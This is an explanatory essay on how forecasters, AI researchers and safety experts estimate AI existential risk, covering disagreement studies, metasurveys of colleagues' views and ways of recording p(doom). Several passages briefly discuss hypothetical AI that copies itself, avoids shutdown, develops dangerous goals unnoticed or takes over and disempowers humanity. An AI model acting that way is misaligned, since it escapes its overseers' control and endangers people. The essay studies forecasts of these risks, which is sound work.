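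At the start, the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 25% among the concerned and 0.10% among the sceptics. After eight weeks they were 20% and 0.12%. Not all of this small convergence was due to argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to give AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4.

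This is probably the best evidence against the idea that the groups disagree because they don't know each other's arguments. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well. But the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. A typical AI researcher who has never thought much about the subject might be more like the newcomers at Harvard.

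The study also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under permanent AI control wouldn't count, though it would probably count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey.

### Reasoning about the unprecedented

The two sides in the *Roots of Disagreement* study agreed on some questions that might seem central to the debate. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery.

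The two groups disagreed about the speed of change. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

This difference came partly from the historical precedents each group started with. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both are reasonable uses of history, and there is no neutral rule for deciding which precedent fits AI better.

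The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Differences in trust at each step can produce a much larger difference in the final estimate. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five steps, including that AI will develop dangerous goals and that people will fail to notice in time. Someone who gives each step a 72% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 19% chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives each step 26% gets 0.12%. These are almost exactly the two groups' final estimates, although neither person is close to certain about any single step.

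The tournament results fit this explanation too. Experts and superforecasters were closest on nuclear war, which has a history of crises and near misses, and furthest apart on AI, which has much less such history. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Knowing about instrumental convergence wouldn't make anyone more worried about nuclear war, so a more general habit of mind probably contributes. People in the same community may also have read the same pessimistic books about all three risks.

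### People who were already worried

Self-selection could produce a field of mostly worried people even if nobody ever changed their mind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students put the risk at 25% or more. Half of these 100 go into AI safety, and so do 2% of the other 900. The field gains 50 worried people and 18 others, so almost three-quarters of its new members are worried.

A direct test would ask students about the risk and then follow them into their careers, but the existing evidence is less direct. About 42% of the experts in the Persuasion Tournament had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts came from a movement that already treated AI as a major danger. One commenter suggested that experts who spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world are probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which is plausible,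 but the tournament didn't test anyone's personality.

Selection may also lower estimates among AI researchers at large, because people who think AI could kill everyone have a reason not to build it. So neither group's median is a neutral starting point. Selection also doesn't show which group is right. For example, someone who becomes a fire inspector because she thinks the local buildings are unsafe may be right.

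The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), recruits experts for their professional standing rather than their interest in existential risk. It regularly surveys more than 330 computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. If knowing a lot about AI were enough to make people expect more dramatic outcomes, these experts' forecasts should differ clearly from those of the superforecasters.

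They mostly don't. In the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. If so, the experts expected this to happen in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. Both groups were predicting the panel's future opinion, which isn't quite the same as predicting AGI. (The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after an error over this kind of distinction.)

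The two groups have also moved closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 with those the same people gave nine months earlier. On its scale, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10, the maximum. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Recent progress in AI may have persuaded the superforecasters to expect a larger impact, which argument alone had not done.

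None of these LEAP questions was about extinction, so the experts and superforecasters could still disagree about that. The median date for AGI among safety leaders at the Summit was 2033, 17 years before the LEAP experts' date, even though the safety leaders' definition included physical jobs. Self-selection would also produce this gap, because people who expect AGI soon have the most reason to work on making it safe.

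### Whose forecasts have been more accurate?

The institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by September 2025. Their records so far therefore give little reason to trust one group more than the other.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at three benchmark scores and at AI reaching gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, experts had given these outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

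That counts only slightly in the experts' favour, because all four results depended on the rapid improvement of language models and so are closer to one test than to four. Experts were further off than superforecasters about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts may have done better on AI simply because they expect technology to advance quickly.

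Accuracy was also unrelated to participants' views on long-term risk. The best forecasters were no more and no less worried than the worst.

Another survey tested the forecasts of a group that resembles the AI safety community. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, analysed 421 people's predictions for 2025. Half expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts were very close on two of five benchmarks. On one of these, a difficult mathematics test, they predicted a top score of 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. Their forecasts of real-world effects were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how much public concern about AI and technology would grow. Those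 who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

LEAP's experts have also underestimated AI. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on a hard programming benchmark was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

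Mathematics has since provided a more dramatic case. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

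The forecasts weren't quite as wrong as they look, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. The Riemann proof therefore can't count for the 2027 forecast, and might not count by 2030 either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030. The experts' 20% could turn out to be a reasonable forecast of whether the Clay Institute would accept a solution in time, even if it was a poor forecast of what AI could do.

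But the rule doesn't explain all the low forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many panellists with low forecasts doubted that AI of the current kind could make the conceptual breakthroughs required. The proof is strong evidence against that view. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were also surprised. Just before the announcement they expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July they expected one in the 2040s (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), though some of these forecasts were probably out of date.

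The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% and the superforecasters' was 20.5%, so the proof doesn't favour experts over superforecasters. It does favour the quarter of experts who gave at least a 50% chance by then, whatever their reasons. We can't learn anything about existential risk from this without knowing whether those experts are also more worried about it than the others, and the published results don't include that.

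### From benchmarks to extinction

Being right about how fast AI improves doesn't make someone right about whether it will kill people. The sceptics in the *Roots of Disagreement* study already thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100. If their 0.12% estimate of the risk depended entirely on powerful AI arriving, becoming certain of its arrival would raise that estimate to only about 0.13%. The other group's estimate would still be more than a hundred times higher.

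Faster progress could matter more than this calculation suggests, because it leaves less time to make AI safe. A researcher who expected 30 years to prepare and now expects five has good reason to raise her estimate. But how much she should raise it depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which benchmark scores don't measure.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence about which group is right. If the concerned group's 20% chance of catastrophe were spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, it would be about 0.3% a year. A year without a catastrophe would then be 99.7% likely on their view and almost 100% likely on the sceptics' view, so both groups should expect most years to pass without one.

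Evidence about how AI behaves is more useful. The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. One of the best questions the two sides found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. If not, the concerned participants would be less worried. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would on average shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

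## Do researchers know what their colleagues think?

After eight weeks of discussion in the *Roots of Disagreement* study, each side could summarise the other's case well. Most researchers learn what their colleagues think more casually, from conferences, social media and friends. These impressions can affect their work. A researcher who believes her colleagues find extinction a silly subject may leave it out of a paper, even if most of them would have taken it seriously.

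Several teams have tested how well researchers can guess their colleagues' opinions. On average, researchers' estimates of the share of colleagues who hold an opinion were almost exact for some opinions and off by 30 percentage points for others.

### How a metasurvey works

In a metasurvey, the organisers ask each person for her own view and her guess at the group's view. They then compare the guesses with the group's actual answers.

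Suppose 70% of a group agree with a statement, and four members guess that 30%, 50%, 60% and 80% do. Their average guess is 55%, which is 15 points too low. Their individual guesses are off by 40, 20, 10 and 10 points, or 20 on average. The 15-point figure measures how far people err in the same direction, and the 20-point figure measures how far off a typical person is. The first can be zero when the second is large. If two people guess 40% and 100%, their average guess is exactly right, but each is off by 30 points.

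The model for later metasurveys comes from philosophy. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers 30 questions, such as whether God exists, and then invited them to predict the results. On the website PhilPapers, participants guessed what share of the faculty at about 100 leading departments would accept or lean towards each answer. Of the 931 people from those departments who answered the original survey in 2009, 216 also made predictions.

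Individual guesses were off by about 15 points on average, according to the fuller analysis by Bourget and Chalmers. On some questions, most philosophers were wrong in the same direction. They thought 68% of their colleagues considered aesthetic value subjective, but only 46% did. They expected 67% to be realists about science, and 87% were. (These figures leave out people who didn't choose one of the main answers.)

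Philosophers guessed, on average, that 60.0% of their colleagues would favour one of the two answers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, and 59.6% did. The average was accurate because high and low guesses cancelled out, but individual guesses were off by 16 points on average. So even when a metasurvey finds that a field's average guess is accurate, a typical member may not know what their colleagues think.

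### What language researchers got wrong

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. Its survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The target group was the 6,323 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, and 327 of them (about 5%) took part. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a list of statements, then guessed how many people in the target group would agree with each.

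| Statement | Average guess | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should give more priority to insights from other fields | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
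| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% |

Respondents misjudged their colleagues most on scaling. They thought the field was split almost evenly on whether more data and computing power would be enough, but about five in six of those who took a side thought they would not be enough. Only 11% of respondents guessed that more than 80% of their colleagues wanted more attention to other fields.

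Michael and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that public debate, especially on social media, amplifies a few loud voices. The other is that people who don't know the answer guess near 50%, which makes rare views look more common than they are and common views look rarer.

The second explanation fits most of the table, but not every error. Half of respondents agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems. If people's only bias had been towards 50%, their average guess would have been about right, but it was at least 12 points too low. Scaling enthusiasts, who tend to think such structure is unnecessary, probably did seem more numerous than they were.

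The answer format may also have caused some error. Respondents chose from five ranges, such as 0–20%, and the team counted each range as its midpoint. Even a perfect guess about scaling would therefore have counted as 10% rather than 17%. This could explain an error of a few points, but not an error of 30 points.

Respondents guessed more accurately about AGI, a term the team deliberately left undefined. Fifty-eight percent agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and the average guess was close to this. Most researchers in 2022 did not make the mistake of thinking that hardly any of their colleagues took AGI seriously.

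More confident respondents did not guess more accurately. Those who were "completely confident" in their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average, slightly more than any other group. Those who were "slightly confident" were the most accurate, with an average error of 18.5 points.

### AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers

In 2024, AE Studio, a for-profit company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 people who worked on technical alignment. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first in the form "I think X" and later in the form "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X".

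Respondents guessed their colleagues' research preferences well, correctly identifying evaluations and interpretability as the most popular directions. Practical work on current models, such as reducing deception, was the next most popular. Getting AI to solve alignment was less popular, and theoretical work, such as designing provably safe systems, was the least popular.

Respondents also misjudged several of their colleagues' other opinions. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They expected colleagues to see progress in AI's capabilities as incompatible with progress in alignment, but the group leaned fairly strongly toward seeing the two as compatible. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives than they expected their colleagues to be.

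AE Studio suggests that researchers don't worry much about accidentally speeding up AI because it is already advancing so fast that alignment research would make little difference. That is possible, but someone might also consider alignment research compatible with making AI more capable because a model that does what people want is more useful. AE Studio had a stake in this result and said it would follow it up in its own research.

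Researchers' preferences about research may be easier to guess than their AGI forecasts because they are more visible. Anyone can see that many papers are about interpretability, but few papers include the author's own forecast for AGI. The people who do announce their forecasts may be those who expect AGI soonest, since they have the most urgent reason to speak.

AE Studio also surveyed about 250 members of the effective altruism community, who overestimated how promising their fellow members considered work on AI risk. They predicted an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, but the real average was 3.84. Their predictions matched the priorities of the movement's main funders better than those of its members, so they may have assumed that other members agreed with how the money was spent.

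### How far to trust the AE Studio results

AE Studio recruited almost all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. One commenter, who had abandoned the survey, suspected that the respondents were mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also listed their employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

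The reply shows that the sample consisted largely of real alignment researchers. But an organisation needed only one respondent to appear on the list, so the list doesn't show whether the sample represented the community in the right proportions. This matters more for a metasurvey than for an ordinary survey, because respondents were guessing the views of the whole alignment community, and AE Studio compared their guesses with the respondents' own answers. If researchers who expect AGI soon were too busy to take part, the guesses could have been right about the community and wrong only about the sample.

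A second problem is that "the community believes" has no exact meaning. Suppose half of a community strongly agrees that AGI will arrive within five years, the other half strongly disagrees, and everyone knows this. If asked what the community believes, they might all choose the middle of the scale. Their guesses would differ greatly from their own answers, although nobody had made a mistake. Others might take the phrase to mean the position that prominent members defend in public. The philosophers and the NLP researchers had a clearer task because they estimated a percentage.

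This ambiguity makes it hard to tell how large the errors were, but it doesn't easily explain why respondents leaned towards agreement when guessing others' views on AGI and away from it when giving their own. The finding also fits the 2026 Summit survey, where only 22% of attendees expected AGI in 2030 or earlier. The broad result is probably right, though it is too uncertain to quote as a precise figure.

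### Guessing colleagues' probabilities

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about digital minds, which it defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Among other things, the experts estimated how likely such systems are to exist by 2040. They also guessed the median answer of the other experts in their own group, and could earn more for good guesses.

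| Group | People | Average guess at the group's median | Real median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts guessed 18 points too low, while the philosophers and other academics were nearly right. Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 34%, although their real medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Perhaps most participants assumed that any group of experts would say about a third, and this happened to be true of the philosophers, so their accuracy may not mean that they know each other better.

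Caviola and Saad offer several explanations for the AI experts' low guess. The experts may have thought their colleagues were too conservative, or professional pressure may have stopped people from saying publicly that digital minds could arrive soon. The survey may also have attracted people who expected digital minds early, and participants may not have allowed for this. In that case, the AI experts' guess could have been accurate for their field as a whole, though too low for the people who answered the survey.

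The groups did better on a second question, about what share of the public will believe in digital minds ten years after the first one exists. All four groups of experts guessed too low, but by no more than 8.4 points, and chance could explain each error.

Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey also provided a small, informal test on existential risk itself. Six days before publishing the results, he described the survey's methods online and invited readers to predict the answers. One reader put the chance of a drastic loss of future value from too little technical safety research at about 4%. He predicted that the survey would find a mean of 14% and a median of 6%, but the actual figures were about 30% and 20%.

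This reader had thought carefully about who would reply. He knew that people at MIRI were especially worried, and he even overestimated their share of the respondents. But he expected a mean of 40% from them and 7% from everyone else, while the actual means were 70% for MIRI and about 19% for people who named another employer. A second reader did better, guessing an average of around 20% for each of Bensinger's two questions. Two volunteers can't show how well people in the field guess in general, but the first one's errors show that someone can know which group is more worried and still greatly underestimate how worried both groups are.

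### False consensus and pluralistic ignorance

Psychologists distinguish two ways of misjudging a group's views. In the **false consensus effect**, people who hold a view give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. In **pluralistic ignorance**, most members of a group privately hold one view but believe most of the others hold a different one.

False consensus can arise when people judge a whole field by the people they know. Suppose 30% of a field expect AGI by 2030. A researcher who expects it works in a team where seven out of ten people agree with her, so she guesses 70%. A sceptic works in a team where one person in ten expects it, so he guesses 10%. Both counted correctly, but their teams aren't random samples of the field. People may also find their own reasons so convincing that they assume others have reached the same conclusion.

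Pluralistic ignorance can arise because people hear what their colleagues say but not what they keep to themselves. If everyone in a meeting doubts a plan but nobody wants to be the first to object, everyone else appears to each person to support it. A vocal minority can have a similar effect. Suppose 20 researchers in a group of 100 expect AGI very soon and each post about it ten times a month, while the other 80 each post once a month to disagree. The minority then writes 200 of the 280 posts, or 71%.

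AE Studio's finding about AGI looks more like pluralistic ignorance than a false consensus effect, because most respondents didn't hold the view they attributed to their colleagues. AE Studio itself described its results as a kind of false consensus effect. Philosophers made the same kind of error about aesthetic value. A small majority thought it objective, but their average guess was that two-thirds of philosophers thought it subjective. NLP researchers made a milder error about scaling, since most rejected the claim but thought that only about half of their colleagues did.

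The AI experts in the digital minds survey thought their colleagues were less willing than they were to predict a dramatic development, whereas the alignment researchers thought their colleagues were more willing. A simple rule, such as assuming that colleagues are privately more moderate than they seem, therefore wouldn't fit both groups. None of these surveys tested whether people had kept quiet because of what they thought others believed, so the cause remains a guess.

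False consensus is harder to find in these results because average guesses can't show it. A test has to compare the guesses of people who hold a view with those of people who don't. The reader who put the risk at 4% and predicted a median of 6% fits the pattern, but may have guessed low for another reason.

Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers slightly underestimated the popularity of their own views, by 2.5 points on average. This can occur even when the false consensus effect is common, meaning that people who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of its popularity than people who reject it. Suppose 80% of a field accept a view. Those who accept it guess that 65% do, and those who reject it guess 55%. Most of the field's members have then underestimated the popularity of their own view, but those who accept the view still give the higher estimate.

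### When one's own view is evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that it can be rational to use one's own opinion as evidence about other people's. A researcher's view is a sample of one from her field, and she would be wrong to ignore it if she knows nothing else about her colleagues.

Suppose she starts by considering every level of agreement from 0% to 100% equally likely, and treats herself as a randomly chosen member. If *k* of the *n* people whose views she knows agree with a statement, her best estimate of the share who agree is

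(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

At first she knows only her own view. If she agrees, she estimates that 2/3 of researchers agree, while a colleague who disagrees estimates 1/3. Neither has reasoned badly, even though the 33-point gap between their estimates looks like a strong false consensus effect.

The difference between their estimates should shrink as they learn more. Suppose they both hear the opinions of ten other colleagues, chosen at random, and three agree. Her estimate is now 5/13, or 38%, and his is 4/13, or 31%. After a survey of a thousand people, their own views should have almost no effect on their estimates. Dawes argues that people go wrong when they give their own opinion more weight than any other respondent's.

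The argument also depends on her being a random member of the group. A safety researcher who chose her job because she was worried about extinction already knows she isn't typical of AI researchers in general, so her own p(doom) shouldn't much affect her guess at theirs. It is better evidence about people who chose the same job for the same reason.

Some people would judge their colleagues' views better if they gave their own view more weight. Many of AE Studio's respondents doubted that AGI would arrive within five years, but apparently trusted their impression of the community over their own doubt, which was a small piece of evidence about what the community thought. A researcher who keeps her doubts to herself might ask whether her colleagues are doing the same.

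### When guesses about colleagues become forecasts

Second-order beliefs can also appear in reports about what experts expect. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its AI panel saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" progress scenario. In this scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer.

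The institute had asked the panellists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario over the slow and moderate ones as the best match for AI progress. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes rather than a probability. Yarrow Bouchard spotted the problem, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why the difference matters.

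Following titotal's reasoning, suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her expected share of votes is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%.

So her correct answer to the institute's question would be 35%, although she believes the chance of rapid progress is only 23%. The error can be larger. Someone with the same view of the panel who predicted a 23% share of votes would believe the chance of rapid progress was only about 5%.

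Her best answer is 35% only because the institute scored forecasts by their squared error. If it had used the absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the share of votes in the more likely case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some panellists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a share of votes, so the average is hard to interpret even when it is labelled correctly.

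The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the question, arguing that even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, it could count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It added that the error had little effect on its main findings because they rested on several pieces of evidence.

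titotal accepts that the rest of the report may be sound and that forecasts need scoring, but would have asked for each panellist's own probability as well. That seems right, because a guess about the panel can't replace it. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate but thinks half the panel will call it rapid gives the same answer as someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel completely.

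The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question about AGI was clearer, because it asked for the probability that most of the panel would agree. The institute describes the answers correctly in its text, but the heading above them is "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100", so someone who reads only the heading could make the same mistake.

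## How can a researcher record their views for comparison?

A researcher can compare her view with a survey's results only if she answers the same question as its respondents. A p(doom) quoted in conversation often leaves open what counts as doom, by when it has to happen, and what people will do to prevent it. Changing any of these assumptions can change one person's estimate severalfold.

### One person, several numbers

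Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), gives his p(doom) as 20%. Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, published the essay after someone misinterpreted his views. His estimates centre on a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. They are detailed enough to show what he might say under other definitions:

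| What counts as doom | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI eliminates humanity, given companies' current safety efforts | His own estimate | 20% |
| The same, or another permanent loss of humanity's potential | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 | 44% |
| AI eliminates humanity after a point of no return by 2030 | 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.20 | At least about 1% |
| AI eliminates humanity, if companies do only what normal business incentives encourage | His own estimate | 50% |

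(Strictly, Alexander estimates the chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. The table assumes that they succeed.)

The figure for 2030 combines a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 with a 25% chance that the point of no return follows within three years. It is a minimum, because AGI could also arrive in 2028, with the point of no return following soon after. The calculation also assumes the estimates are independent, though faster progress might well make a disaster more likely.

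Whether Alexander is above or below the median depends on the definition used. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which produced the 25% median for Summit attendees, covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Alexander's 20% is below that median, but his 44%, which is probably the closer match to the survey question, is above it. The match isn't exact because the 44% includes permanent rule by a human dictator, which he might not call the disempowerment of humanity.

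Alexander also thinks there is about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. This hardly changes his p(doom), because he expects a pause mainly to delay the danger, and his estimate has no end date. He thinks a good pause could delay it by 20 to 50 years, so the chance of a pause would make a large difference to his estimate if the question were about extinction by 2050.

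Even someone who works on AI safety full time can give probabilities for two outcomes that are just as far apart. In a comment on the Summit survey, Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who gives a 25% chance that a takeover would lead to human extinction within 300 years. Together these estimates imply about a 9% chance of extinction by that route (0.35 × 0.25). Someone who heard only the 35% figure would think Shlegeris was much more worried than someone who heard only the 9% figure.

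Assumptions about policy are the hardest to specify. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, allowing for the efforts he expected people to make. When a reader asked about a world with no policy effort, he suggested 50%. He then said 50% was closer to his estimate for takeover by AIs that humans had built if nobody tried to avoid it, compared with 15% with the efforts he expected. If nobody ever tried, he thought eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely. But he doubted that "no effort" described a coherent world, since companies have their own reasons to keep control of their products.

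In their Harvard survey, Kestin and Soares asked about AI development on the assumption that it would be unimpeded. A person could therefore match the Harvard audience's initial median of 50% and still fall below the Summit median of 25% without changing her views.

Whole panels' answers vary in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the LEAP experts' median estimates of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years:

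| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The same panel gave a median probability of 62% to a much milder outcome by 2050, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage.

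A researcher who doesn't assume either scenario can't compare her estimate directly with this table. Suppose she accepts both of the panel's estimates for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance. Her overall estimate would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%, which matches neither of the panel's estimates.

### Bensinger's AI Views Snapshots

Recording several beliefs separately avoids some of these problems. Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of people working on long-term risks from AI, thought online arguments paid too much attention to whether someone was a "doomer" or an "accelerationist". In 2023 he published AI Views Snapshots, a one-page chart of statements to which people assign probabilities. Many of them concern "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They include:

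- STEM+ AI will exist by 2035.
- If people build it, AIs will be able to disempower humanity within ten years.
- If people build it, AIs will actually do so within ten years.
- Governments will generally be reasonable in how they handle AI risk.
- Never building STEM+ AI would be a tragedy on an unprecedented scale.

For each statement, people choose one of several broad probability bands, ranging from below 1% to above 99%. They can also mark which other answers a reasonable and informed person could hold. Two people who both think disempowerment is unlikely may disagree about whether someone who calls it likely is unreasonable. A p(doom) estimate doesn't capture that difference. But "reasonable and informed" is vague. One reader took it to describe fewer than 1,000 people on Earth, and possibly fewer than 100.

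The chart keeps the answers separate instead of combining them into a score, so two people can compare their profiles line by line. One reader made a spreadsheet for doing this.

Readers also found problems with the wording. One pointed out that the statement about what AIs will be *able* to do within ten years could refer to any point in the decade or only to its end. The two could differ because humans might be vulnerable for a while and then learn to defend themselves. Another statement, that the first STEM+ AI would disempower humanity within three months, combines the speed of AI progress with whether the AI is misaligned, so someone who disagrees could be rejecting either part. The same reader asked whether an aligned AI that took over and created a utopia would count as disempowering humanity.

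A third statement was that if AI wiped out humanity and colonised the universe, the future would go about as well as if humanity had survived, or better. One reader imagined that an AI-only future had a 1% chance of being great and was otherwise mediocre, while a human future had a 40% chance of being great. If the two are independent, the AI-only future turns out at least as well with a probability of

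0.01 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 60%.

But someone who compares the two futures' overall prospects would say that the AI-only one is clearly worse, and might answer 1%.

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, answered that STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 but not by 2100. Tang expected human scientists to improve so much in the meantime that AI would no longer be better than the best of them, though one reader thought the answer was a contradiction. The definition compares AI with humans, so a change in either can affect whether AI meets it.

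### Short questionnaires and quizzes

Isabel Dahlgren, in *The spectrum of views on AI safety*, wanted something that people could answer at a party. Dahlgren proposes five questions:

- In what year will AI bring about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution?
- With no further regulation, how likely is it that AI gradually disempowers humanity before 2050?
- Do the main risks come from bad actors or from AI systems themselves?
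- How heavily should governments regulate AI?
- Should leading AI companies have to open-source their models?

Dahlgren's version of p(doom) is much clearer than the usual one because it fixes the outcome, the deadline and the policy. She says each question translates naturally into a scale from −1 to 1, and would use the first three as the axes of a three-dimensional plot. But she doesn't give a rule for converting answers into scores. If −1 stands for 2030 and 1 for 2100, an answer of 2040 scores about −0.7. If 1 stands for 2050 instead, the same answer scores 0. Two people can compare their scores only if they use the same endpoints, and comparing the years would be simpler.

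Other tools work like political quizzes, placing users on one or more scales based on their responses to a series of statements. *Survey* announces a pilot quiz that takes about five to ten minutes and uses six scales, including one on whether artificial systems could ever be conscious. The *AI Safety Compass* has 40 questions and places people on two axes. One runs from scepticism about AI risks to prioritising safety research, and the other from restricted to open access to AI.

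Similar tests use different axes. *AI compass tests*, a comparison on a personal blog, describes Keaton's AI Future Compass, which has 20 questions about whether AI will be beneficial or dangerous on an existential scale and whether human institutions will handle it safely. Willison (2026), in *The AI Compass*, describes a 29-question quiz with axes from bad to good and from overhyped to transformative. It also assigns people to one of 30 types, and it assigned Willison to "The Garage Tinkerer", which listed him as its patron saint.

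These quizzes are quick and fun, but a position on one can't be converted into a position on another. For example, a person in the "dangerous" half of Keaton's compass could be on either side of the AI Safety Compass's access axis.

### Written statements

A written statement can define every term and give reasons for every number, as Alexander's does. For most of his estimates, he also gives the arguments for a higher and a lower figure. This makes it much easier to find out why someone disagrees with him.

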